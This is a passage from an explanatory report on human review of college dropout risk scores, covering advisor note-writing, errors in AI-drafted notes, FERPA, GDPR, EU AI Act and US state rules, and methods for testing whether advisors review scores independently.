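| 7. Data errors | None. | Chemistry uses a separate website, so the login count misses that work. The balance is correct. |
| 8. Follow-up | Will monitor. | Checked 16 October: aid increased. Registered for spring on 12 November. |

In line 1, the first note restates the score in words, and Martin could have written it without opening Leah's file. The second note gives his level of concern and the evidence for it. If her assignments had all been on time, he might have written "no concern" and then found that he disagreed with the score.

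**Line 2.** The first note has only one source, but at least the writer disclosed it. The second lists two records that someone else can open to check what Martin wrote.

**Line 3.** In the first note, "low engagement" repeats the login count where Leah's account should be. The second note records what she said, attributes it to her, and omits how much she owes.

**Line 4.** The reason in the first note would be true of all 80 students in Martin's queue. In the second, Martin agrees that Leah needs help but rejects one obvious kind, and gives a reason a colleague could dispute.

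**Line 5.** Only the second note shows whether Leah answered, which Priya needs to know to decide whether to try again.

In line 6, "support services" could mean any of a dozen offices. The second note names the office and the request, as Virginia Tech's *Documenting Student Interactions in Navigate* (2025) recommends, and records that Leah went.

**Line 7.** "None" might mean that Martin found no errors or that he never looked. The second note identifies a problem that affects other students besides Leah. If 200 students take that chemistry course, the model undercounts the work of all of them.

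In **line 8**, "Will monitor" doesn't specify who will do what, or by when. The second note includes a date and a result, although Leah might have registered without the extra aid.

A good note doesn't have to be as long as the second one. For a different student, Martin might write, "Paid balance on 28 September, after the score ran. Grades steady. No contact needed." This shows more judgement than the first note because it records a fact that the score missed and a decision that follows from it.

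Martin could still invent a detailed note, or write it weeks later to fill a gap. But someone could check the second note against information held by the email system, the aid office and the chemistry department, and would have almost nothing to check the first against.

### What to leave out

Virginia Tech tells staff to keep diagnoses, medical conditions, financial status and Title IX matters, which include sexual harassment and assault, out of their notes. The ban on diagnoses covers the student's family too. Staff may write that a student receives accommodations for a disability, but not which ones. The university also audits notes for sensitive information.

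Universities disagree about how vague advisors' notes on sensitive matters should be. Virginia Tech would replace a mention of depression and anxiety with "mental health challenges" but still name the counselling referral. The University of Maryland suggests writing only "personal problems". Washburn University (2023) accepts a note about transport difficulties but not one saying that a student is homeless. Missouri State University asks advisors to record referrals "of a non-sensitive nature", which would exclude counselling.

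Advisors can decide what to include by asking whether a detail would change what the next advisor does. The note should include Leah's late shifts, because they affect when she can take classes, but not her family's debts. In its examples, Montana Tech similarly prefers stating that the advisor referred the student to financial aid over describing the family's finances. For a sensitive referral, the note could record the referral without naming the service, which would keep the details in its own records.

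Immigration status is not on Virginia Tech's list, but the case for leaving it out is at least as strong. Disclosure could harm the student far more than recording it in an advising note is likely to help. Advisors can also reveal it by accident, for example by explaining why a student can't get federal aid when "Referred to the aid office to discuss options" is enough.

Speculation and negative labels are easier to rule out. Washburn University's example of what not to write is a guess that a student has depression. Nazareth University lists "Clueless" and "nice but not smart enough to make it in this program" among the comments to exclude, and advises staff to "Describe, do not evaluate". An advisor who reads such a comment before meeting the student may look for evidence that it is true. Staff who write "missed three appointments" instead of "unreliable" give the same warning and leave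 room for an explanation.

A high-risk band can influence the next reader in the same way. The college needs to keep the old score so it can explain and check the decision, but it doesn't have to put the score at the top of the student's page. The software could store it in a separate part of the record, open to analysts and anyone who has to answer questions about the decision. The stored factors need similar protection, since "unpaid balance" is financial information even if Martin never types it.

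UWM tells staff to leave out subjective opinions or interpretations about the student, which seems to conflict with asking for the advisor's own view. The University of Denver is less strict. In the guidance for its advising platform, DU Inspire, it asks staff to consider whether a detail is fact or personal perspective, and whether the note makes the difference clear. A review record should follow Denver's approach but limit opinion to the decision. For example, Leah's advisor could write "Tutoring won't help, because her finished work is good", which is a judgement about what to do, but should leave out "She isn't motivated", which is a judgement about Leah.

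Virginia Tech gives a good example of replacing a prediction about a student with facts. The advisor records the grade average and courses that a new major requires, and notes having discussed academic support with the student, instead of writing that the student probably won't get the grades.

Advisors shouldn't rely on a "private" setting to protect details that don't belong in a note. The University of Maryland treats private notes as outside the student's record if the advisor doesn't share them and keeps them out of the advising file. But Virginia Tech and Hood College tell staff that a note in the platform is part of the record even if they haven't shared it. The safest course is to write every note as if the student will read it.

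### Time, stock phrases and what students will say

Writing the record takes time that advisors could spend with students. Suppose the software fills in its own fields, and Martin needs one minute for a short note and five for a full one. If 50 of his 80 flags need only a short note, he will spend 3 hours and 20 minutes writing, compared with 6 hours and 40 minutes if he wrote a full note for every flag. UWM already advises staff to write more or less depending on the student's needs, and to skip the note when the platform has captured the message they sent.

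The form should take about as long to complete whether the advisor accepts or rejects the score, so that it doesn't reward agreement.

Required fields also encourage stock phrases. Ohio State's *Tips for Success* (2018) suggests keeping a document of common comments, such as directions for finding a class, to paste into notes. UWM warns against copied, generic sentences that offer no insight. Both are right, because directions are the same for every student but the reason for a decision usually varies. A college can let advisors paste standard advice but ask them to type the reason for each decision.

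Advisors must also be able to give uncomfortable answers in the record. If "I did not open the file" leads to a reprimand, advisors will tick "reviewed transcript" instead, much as some advisors in Jones's study clicked around to satisfy their managers. The college would then have complete records but no way to tell which were true.

Students may also confide less, a drawback that is harder to measure. Leah might not mention her shifts if she knows other staff can read what she says, and the college would then lose the kind of information that makes human review worth having.

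Writing the note with the student may reduce this risk. Ohio State traces the practice to social work, where clients help document their own assessment and treatment. Bret Hirsch proposed it for advising in a 2017 article in *Academic Advising Today*, published by NACADA, the professional association for academic advisors, as a way to collaborate more closely with students and help advisors manage their paperwork. UWM suggests that the advisor end the meeting by asking the student what was most important to write down.

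Shared writing works well for the student's account, the referral and the next steps. It works less well for the advisor's view of the score, because an advisor may hesitate to write "the model is probably right about her" with the student sitting beside him. Martin could record his first view before the meeting and write the rest with Leah. He should still record that view in words he would be willing to explain to her.

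### Notes drafted by AI

According to EAB's *Navigate360 AI* page, staff can use live transcription and AI summaries to record the important points of a meeting while paying more attention to the student. East Tennessee State University uses EAB's summary tool, which transcribes up to 90 minutes of conversation and writes a summary in a style the advisor chooses. The advisor then edits and saves the summary. The tool can also summarise an uploaded file or typed notes.

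The university's rules for EAB's tool treat its output as a first draft. Staff must get the student's spoken consent to the transcription, correct the summary, and remove sensitive details and comments about instructors. They should also tell a student who shares something sensitive that the summary will leave it out. The university gives the example of "COM", which staff use for "change of major" but the tool interprets as "Communications". An uncorrected summary could list the wrong major for a student.

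Other professions have found more serious errors. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England found these errors in tools used by Britain's health service. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, describes research with social workers and others in 17 British local authorities. Most of the social workers were enthusiastic about AI transcription because it gave them more time for people, but they had also caught false reports of suicidal thoughts in its output. The time they spent checking ranged from a few minutes to hours.

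*For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. If Martin met all 80 flagged students and took as long over each draft, he would spend six hours editing.

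He would need to check names, dates, course codes and amounts, and whether the draft summary attributes each statement to the right person. For example, it might say "Leah wants to drop chemistry" when Martin had asked whether dropping chemistry would help. He would also need to look for promises he made that the summary leaves out.

He should do this soon after the meeting. According to East Tennessee State's guidance, neither the platform nor any outside service keeps the recording or transcript after he saves the summary. That protects Leah's privacy, but it means nobody can later compare the note with the conversation.

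Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but even an accurate transcript won't include reasoning that Martin didn't say aloud. He looked at Leah's assignments before the meeting and ruled out tutoring. If he didn't explain why during the meeting, any reason given in the summary is a guess. Martin therefore has to write lines 1 and 4 of the second note himself.

For the same reason, a fluent note is weak evidence of review. A specific, well-organised note was once a sign that somebody had spent time on the case. Now software can turn Leah's stored factors into a sentence such as "Leah's recent decline in online activity, together with an outstanding balance, suggests that she would benefit from proactive support." This sounds more thoughtful than Martin's first note but contains no more information. EAB supplies both the risk score and the AI assistants on the same platform, so a college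 could easily get a score from one part of the software and a polished restatement of it from another.

Fluent wording may also make advisors less likely to question a draft. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows experts can miss errors in their own field. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were categories rather than prose, and 12 of the 40 test cases had a wrong one, so the figures aren't an estimate of how often advisors would approve a bad draft.

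Keeping the AI's draft next to the final note would show what the advisor changed. Researchers can measure this with edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. If Martin approved 80 drafts in a row without changing a word, the college would have good reason to ask how closely he read them. Edits alone are weak evidence of close reading, since he might have changed only the tone. An addition such as "chemistry uses a separate website" is much better evidence, because the draft could not have contained it unless Martin or Leah had brought it up.

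## What does the law require of the review and the record?

In the United States, no general federal law requires a person to review a risk score before a college acts on it. Federal law mainly covers discrimination and students' rights over stored information. European and British law address human review only for decisions with serious effects, and most retention flags lead to an email at most.

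### FERPA and advising notes

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education, including through student aid. The regulations on the department's *FERPA* page define education records as records that are directly related to a student and maintained by the institution or a party acting for it. Martin's review note about Leah meets both conditions, even if it is stored on a vendor's server. On a plain reading, her stored risk score meets them too, although the definition doesn't mention predictions.

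If Leah asks to see these records, the university must let her see them within 45 days and respond to reasonable requests for an explanation. It can't destroy the records while her request is outstanding. The regulations don't specify whether an explanation must cover how the model weighted her unpaid balance or only what a score of 0.38 means.

FERPA doesn't require Martin to write a note or the university to keep old scores. If the software overwrites Leah's score every night, by November she can inspect only the latest one.

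Advisors sometimes want to keep candid notes from students. FERPA exempts a note only if it stays in the sole possession of the person who made it, serves only as a personal memory aid, and is not accessible or revealed to anyone except a temporary substitute. The Department explained in the Federal Register (2000) that a counsellor who observes a student and writes herself a reminder can keep it private, provided she shares it with nobody. The Department had also proposed to deny the exemption to notes used in decisions about a student, but withdrew that wording after commenters objected. Even so, the exemption does not cover a note written to explain a decision to other people, because such a note is more than a memory aid.

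Notes in a shared advising platform usually don't qualify for the exemption because colleagues can open them. A colleague who covers for Martin for a week is a temporary substitute, but Priya, who takes over his students permanently, is not.

It is less clear whether a note stays exempt when others could open it but haven't. AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors* (2026), a column from the association of college registrars, advises that a note on a university platform can stay exempt if only its author has access. If others could open it "even in theory", the column warns of a greater risk that the note loses its exemption once somebody does. A stricter AACRAO reply treats a note as an education record as soon as others can access it, which is closer to the regulation's wording. Neither reply settles whether an IT administrator's access counts.

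Some universities have stricter rules than the regulation. William & Mary tells staff that emails can never qualify as private notes. UW-Green Bay treats a note as part of the official record if it contains specific academic information or information that identifies the student. The federal definition doesn't include this content test, but an advisor who follows the stricter rule is unlikely to violate the regulation.

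### Correcting a note or a score

Leah can ask the university to amend a record that she believes is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of her privacy. If it refuses, she can have a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome, and the university must give its decision and reasons in writing. If she loses, she can add her own statement to the record. The university must keep that statement with the disputed part of the record and include it whenever it discloses that part.

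These rights are more useful for correcting facts than for challenging judgements. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *An Eligible Student Guide to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act* (2023), a college doesn't have to let students use them to challenge substantive decisions, such as grades and other evaluations of their performance. Leah could correct a note that records three missed appointments when she missed only one, but she probably couldn't make the university remove Martin's view that tutoring won't help.

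Her score is harder to classify. If the balance behind it was wrong, the model still calculated 0.38, but that score is misleading about her. She has a good case for having the balance corrected. The law is unsettled on whether the university must also correct or annotate the old score.

A student can't sue a college for breaking FERPA, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). She can complain to the Department of Education within 180 days, and the Department can withhold federal funds from a college that won't comply.

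The definitions above were current on 9 July 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 99.3 What definitions apply to these regulations?*, but the rules may change. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) reports that the Department planned to begin work in September on revising the definition of education records and the rules on sharing them with vendors. Such rulemaking normally takes many months, so the existing definition should still apply in December 2026.

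### Discrimination law after July 2026

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades the U.S. Department of Education's regulations also covered disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group more than others without adequate justification. *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) removed that liability on 24 July 2026. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, as the Department confirmed in its announcement.

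Students have been unable to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI in court since the Supreme Court's 2001 ruling in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, as the National Law Review explains. The July rule ended the Department's own enforcement as well. The rule may not last, because the Department did not seek public comment first, K-12 Dive reports. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, expect a legal challenge and note that state civil rights laws remain in force. The federal rules on sex and disability are separate, so a college that marks down a student for absences caused by a disability, for example, still has to consider disability law.

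The change leaves colleges with an awkward choice about whether to include race in their models. If a model leaves race out and underestimates Black students' risk, as Bird and colleagues found in Virginia, that gap alone no longer breaches the Department's Title VI regulations. If the college adds race to narrow the gap, it is explicitly using race to decide whom to help and could face a complaint of intentional discrimination. The University of Oregon's argument that its model only allocates support might persuade a court, but a college can't count on it.

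The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in November 2024, was the federal guidance that dealt most directly with risk scores, but it no longer applies. It described a high school whose dropout model used race as an input. The software put red flags next to pupils' names on class lists, and an assistant principal kept flagged pupils out of college visits because he thought the visits would be a waste of time. The Department's civil rights office would probably have had reason to investigate.

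In another example, a school used a software risk score to decide punishments. The software had been trained on discriminatory discipline records, but the principal told parents to trust it because it didn't use pupils' race.

The guidance never had the force of law, and the Department has formally rescinded it. A complaint like the one about college visits could still succeed, because the school used race and then denied pupils an opportunity. The complaint about punishments would be harder to pursue now without evidence that the school meant to discriminate.

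The Department's July 2025 letter on AI allows schools and colleges to spend federal grants on AI tools, including for advising, if they comply with existing law. It doesn't set a test for adequate human review.

### When a score is itself a decision

If Leah's university were in Germany, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a university relies on the contract or consent exception, the student must at least be able to give her own view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

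Article 22 may apply to a college's risk scores even if an advisor always acts last. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

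The Court was closing a gap in which the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency would have had no duty to explain it under Article 22 if calculating the score didn't count as a decision. The gap is smaller for a college, which is usually responsible for both the score and the decision, with the vendor working on its instructions. It is therefore unsettled whether the ruling makes a college's own score a separate decision. But a committee that rejects nearly every student with a high risk score would find it hard to argue that the score didn't determine its decisions. The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong.

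The effect on the student must also be significant. European data protection regulators give university admission as an example. An email inviting Leah to a meeting has far too small an effect, even if Martin sends it without opening her file, because she can ignore it and lose nothing.

A score could have a significant effect on a student if it keeps her from getting help. Suppose the university automatically gave €2,500 grants to students who scored above the threshold. A student who scored just below it and had to leave over an unpaid bill could argue that the score had significantly affected her education.

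Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, students keep their other GDPR rights, such as the rights to see and correct their data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a college should check the current text before relying on the details.

### Does the AI Act cover dropout prediction?

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists four such uses in education:

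- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning
- assessing the level of education a person should receive or can access
- detecting cheating in tests.

The list doesn't mention dropout prediction, and a score that predicts only whether Leah will return next term doesn't fit any of the four uses neatly, because staying enrolled is not a learning outcome. A system that predicts she will fail chemistry is more likely to be high-risk if the university uses the prediction to assign tutoring, since that could count as evaluating her learning in order to steer it. If the score helps decide whether she may enter a programme, the system is almost certainly high-risk.

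The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile people. Predicting a student's behaviour from her personal data is profiling, so a dropout system that falls under Annex III isn't exempt, even if an advisor makes the final decision.

Classification depends on what the provider, usually the vendor, intends the system to be used for. A college that buys software intended for offering support and then uses it to restrict access to a programme may take on the provider's duties.

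Simple systems may fall outside the Act. A rule that people wrote, such as flagging students with 20 absences, is not AI under the Act. It is less certain whether the Act covers a model like EAB's logistic regression, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some basic statistical methods without drawing a clear line.

For a high-risk system, the college must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. An advisor who sees only a coloured band would have trouble doing any of this. The college must also tell students that it uses the system in decisions about them. Most public universities will have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

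The system must record events automatically, and the college must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months can be too short to check a review. If the system flags Leah on 29 September and the college deletes the log at the end of March, nobody can consult it when she leaves in May.

A student can demand an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The college must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

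None of the high-risk duties applies to education yet. The EU published an amendment on 24 July 2026 that entered into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so students probably can't use it before then either.

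### What counts as human involvement?

The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with its own rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

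The new rules make automated decisions easier to justify. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A university can automate a significant decision about a student if it informs her, lets her respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention when she asks. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

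The ICO published draft guidance on these rules, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), for consultation on 31 March 2026. According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO expects employers to ensure that a person can influence a decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

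California has the most precise test. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), human review takes a tool outside that definition only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Martin has the authority, but if he spends 30 seconds on a file and sees no reasons for the score, he probably fails the requirement to analyse the output and perhaps the requirement to know how to interpret and use it.

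The regulations apply to significant decisions, which include those that provide or deny "education enrollment or opportunities", PYMNTS reports. Students can opt out in certain contexts and find out how the technology contributed to a decision, according to the National Law Review. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

However, the underlying law covers only for-profit businesses above certain size thresholds. It applies to a large for-profit college, but not to the University of California, the state's community colleges or private non-profit universities such as Stanford. For most of the state's colleges, California's test is therefore a useful standard but not a legal duty.

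In May 2026 Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, and passed a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law covers tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A tool can influence a decision that a person makes, so adding a reviewer doesn't take the tool outside the law, although it can in California.

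Colorado's new AI law shifts the focus from preventing discrimination to being open about the technology, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The remaining duties cover transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

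### An email and a closed programme

In the first case, Martin sends Leah a friendly email because of her flag. In the second, she applies to the university's nursing programme. Software recommends rejecting anyone with a risk score above 0.35, and hers is 0.38. The admissions committee spends about a minute on each file and accepts 59 of the software's 60 recommendations, including the one to reject her. The table shows how each law would treat the two cases if it applied to her university.

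| Law | Flag leads to an email | Score helps bar her from nursing |
|---|---|---|
| FERPA | She can inspect the score and the note | Same, and she can correct wrong facts but can't force a new decision |
| Title VI | Little to complain about unless staff contact students because of race | Stronger complaint if race raised her score |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Effect too small | Probably applies, because the committee drew strongly on the score |
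| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably not high-risk if the system only guides support, but unsettled | High-risk |
| UK rules | Effect too small | Safeguards apply unless the committee's involvement was meaningful |
| California, for-profit colleges | Not a significant decision | Applies unless the reviewers meet all three conditions |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Probably not consequential | Probably applies, because the score influenced the decision |

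The committee's members had only a minute per file. The 59 acceptances alone don't prove that they failed to think, but the GDPR requires the university to be able to demonstrate that it complied.

In the United States, Leah's best argument might come from an older line of cases. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a public university's dismissal of a student who had failed an important examination, because the faculty had considered his whole record. The Court told judges to respect academic decisions unless the people responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment".

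Leah could argue that a committee that simply adopted the software's recommendation did not exercise professional judgment. She would face obstacles, since she is seeking a place she has never held and courts rarely overturn academic decisions. No well-known ruling decides whether following a risk score counts as professional judgment. If a court took up the question, a log showing that someone opened her file for a minute and clicked "accept" would help Leah more than the university.

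## How can an institution test whether review is independent?

How often an advisor agreed with the score is a poor measure of independence, though it is the easiest figure to take from review records. Suppose two advisors, Owen and Dana, each review 200 scores, including 20 that an auditor has deliberately made wrong. Each accepts 180 scores and rejects 20.

| | Owen | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores rejected | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
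| Sound scores rejected | 18 of 180 | 2 of 180 |
| Agreement with the score | 90% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 10% | 90% |

Owen rejected one in ten of the wrong scores and one in ten of the sound ones, so he did no better than if he had rejected a tenth of them at random. To distinguish his review from Dana's, the college has to know which scores were wrong, which it doesn't in ordinary work. It can either create test cases where it knows whether the score is wrong, or compare advisors' decisions with and without the score. Published examples from student advising are scarce, so most of the results below come from medicine, courts and child protection.

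### Asking for a view before showing the score

The easiest method is to have the advisor record a level of concern and a decision before the software shows the score, then record a final decision afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies for over-reliance. The college needs to keep both entries, with times, so that it can count how often advisors moved towards the score.

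*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* used this design in radiography. When the AI was right, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points between their first and final answers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The researchers could calculate this because they knew the correct diagnosis. A college using live cases can measure only how much its advisors changed their judgments, and an advisor who changed a judgment may have learned something from the score.

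The list also has to include some unflagged students, or advisors could infer that everyone on it has a high score. Writing down a first view makes people think harder than they otherwise would, so the results may overstate how independent review is in an office that doesn't normally ask for one.

### Wrong scores on closed cases

A more direct test is to show advisors some wrong scores and see what they do. Doing this with current students could deprive a student of help. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* rejects the equivalent test in admissions as ethically impermissible, which is why its experiment used two equally accurate models instead. A college can avoid the problem by using the files of students who have already graduated or left.

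The analyst removes the names and cuts each file off at the date of the original flag. Some advisors see the original score and others see an altered one. A careful reader should be able to catch the alteration. For example, the altered score might reflect an unpaid balance when the bill in the file shows that the student paid. Changing 0.38 to 0.45 would be a poor test, because nobody could tell from one file which score was right.

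Some advisors need to see the same file with its original score, because people also make mistakes unaided. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. People who saw no suggestions also got some of the same questions wrong, though significantly fewer, so the AI did not cause all of those errors.

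Medical studies suggest that such a test can be small. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

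Wrong scores must also be rare enough that the system stays believable. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion*. The auditor has to count the sound scores that advisors reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured both errors with an invented AI that was right 86% of the time. Medical students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely both to follow it when it was wrong and to ignore it when it was right.

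The *Human review* guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists a similar test as one option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful. In this test, which it calls "mystery shopping", reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

The main weakness of this test is that advisors reviewing closed files can't ask the student questions. Martin learned about Leah's night shifts by talking to her, and the test doesn't measure that skill. Advisors may also be more careful when they know the files are a test, so a bad result is more informative than a good one.

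Sometimes a software fault puts wrong scores on live cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores that child protection workers in Allegheny County saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled as mandatory investigations and 57% of the cases given that label by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

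A college can do the same whenever it discovers a data error, such as late scholarship payments recorded as unpaid bills. It recalculates the scores and uses the stored originals to check whether advisors treated the affected students differently from others with the same displayed score.

### A colleague who does not see the score

In a blind second review, a colleague examines the same file without the score and decides separately. Suppose advisors who saw the scores chose to contact 45 of 50 flagged students, and their colleagues would have contacted 30 of the same 50. Seeing the scores may account for much of the gap, but the students' own advisors may also have known things that were not in the file.

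Raw agreement between two people can mislead too. If each would contact half of all students, they would agree half the time by tossing coins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two advisors agree on 75 of 100 files and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, κ is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. A low kappa may mean that one advisor is careless, or only that the office has never agreed on who needs help. A high kappa doesn't prove that either advisor is right, because colleagues with the same training can make the same mistakes.

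### Students the model did not flag

All of these checks are incomplete if they cover only flagged students, because they leave out students with low risk scores, the group neglected in advising. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes the same gap in recruitment, where a hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses but may reject a low-scoring candidate with a click.

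An institution can draw a random sample of unflagged students and put their files in the ordinary queue without marking them. If advisors find no one who needs help among 100 such students, the true share of unflagged students who need help is probably below 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). In a college with 3,200 unflagged students, up to about 95 of them could still need help. The sample also can't reveal problems that don't show up in a student's file, which both the model and the advisor will miss.

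### Hiding the score at random

If an institution chooses at random which cases show a score, any systematic difference in decisions between cases with and without one is due to the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) reports the first field experiment of this kind with a judge, who saw the risk assessment only for even-numbered cases.

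Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, explain why such a design can give the wrong answer. It assumes that showing a score in one case doesn't affect the next, but people like to work consistently. Suppose Martin uses scores only when he has them for more than 60% of his students. If the college hides half the scores, he ignores the other half, and the experiment finds no effect. When the college later shows him every score, he starts to follow them. Raji and Liu also model reviewers who respond less after seeing many high-risk predictions or many mistakes. In both cases, the result depends on the threshold and the model chosen for the test.

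One solution is to show different advisors different proportions of the scores, but this requires far more than ten advisors. A college that hides a student's score should still send the advisor the student's file, with the reason for its selection removed.

Grimon and Mills ran this kind of test well in their child protection trial. Each family kept its assignment if someone reported it again, so teams never saw scores for the comparison group during the trial. When the score was available, teams' discussion notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" or "prior". A model given only the topics of the notes could predict, slightly better than chance, whether the team had access to the score.

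### Notes, review times and override rates

A college can also read a sample of notes on accepted flags and look for a reason that the score couldn't have supplied. Two readers, working separately, compare each note with the factors the software displayed. Of the two sample notes on Leah, only the detailed one would pass. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements and requiring a reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing.

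The weakness is that a thoughtful advisor who writes terse notes will look bad. If the log covers enough decisions, an analyst can also run the action-swapping test that Schechtman and colleagues used, though that test can't prove expertise.

Review times and override rates are easy to collect, but a college should treat them only as reasons to look closer. If an advisor closes 80 flags in 40 minutes, a manager should ask what happened. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, however, decisions improved when the score was available, but the length of discussions did not change significantly.

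The ICO's older guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, treats routine agreement as a problem when reviewers also can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes examining the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change outcomes. For a college, that means checking what happened after each of 20 overrides. If Martin closed a flag as a clerical error and the student still received an automatic warning, his override had no effect.

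### Why later enrolment is a poor answer key

Help given to flagged students affects whether they leave, so the college can't replace these checks by waiting a term and judging the flag by which students left.

Suppose 100 students have Leah's risk score of 0.38, and 38 of them would leave without help. Advisors accept all 100 flags, and their help keeps 12 of the 38 enrolled. The records then show 26 leavers and 74 apparent false positives, including the 12 students who stayed because of the help. If the help had never worked, the records would show 38 correct flags instead of 26, and the advisors would look more accurate.

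Retraining the model on these records makes the problem worse. Unless the data include the help, the model will estimate a 26% risk for students like Leah. That is below the university's 30% threshold, so next year the model doesn't flag them, nobody contacts them, and the number who leave returns to 38. Adding a variable for "received help" doesn't reliably fix this, because advisors give the most help to the students they worry about most. The model may then associate meeting an advisor with leaving.

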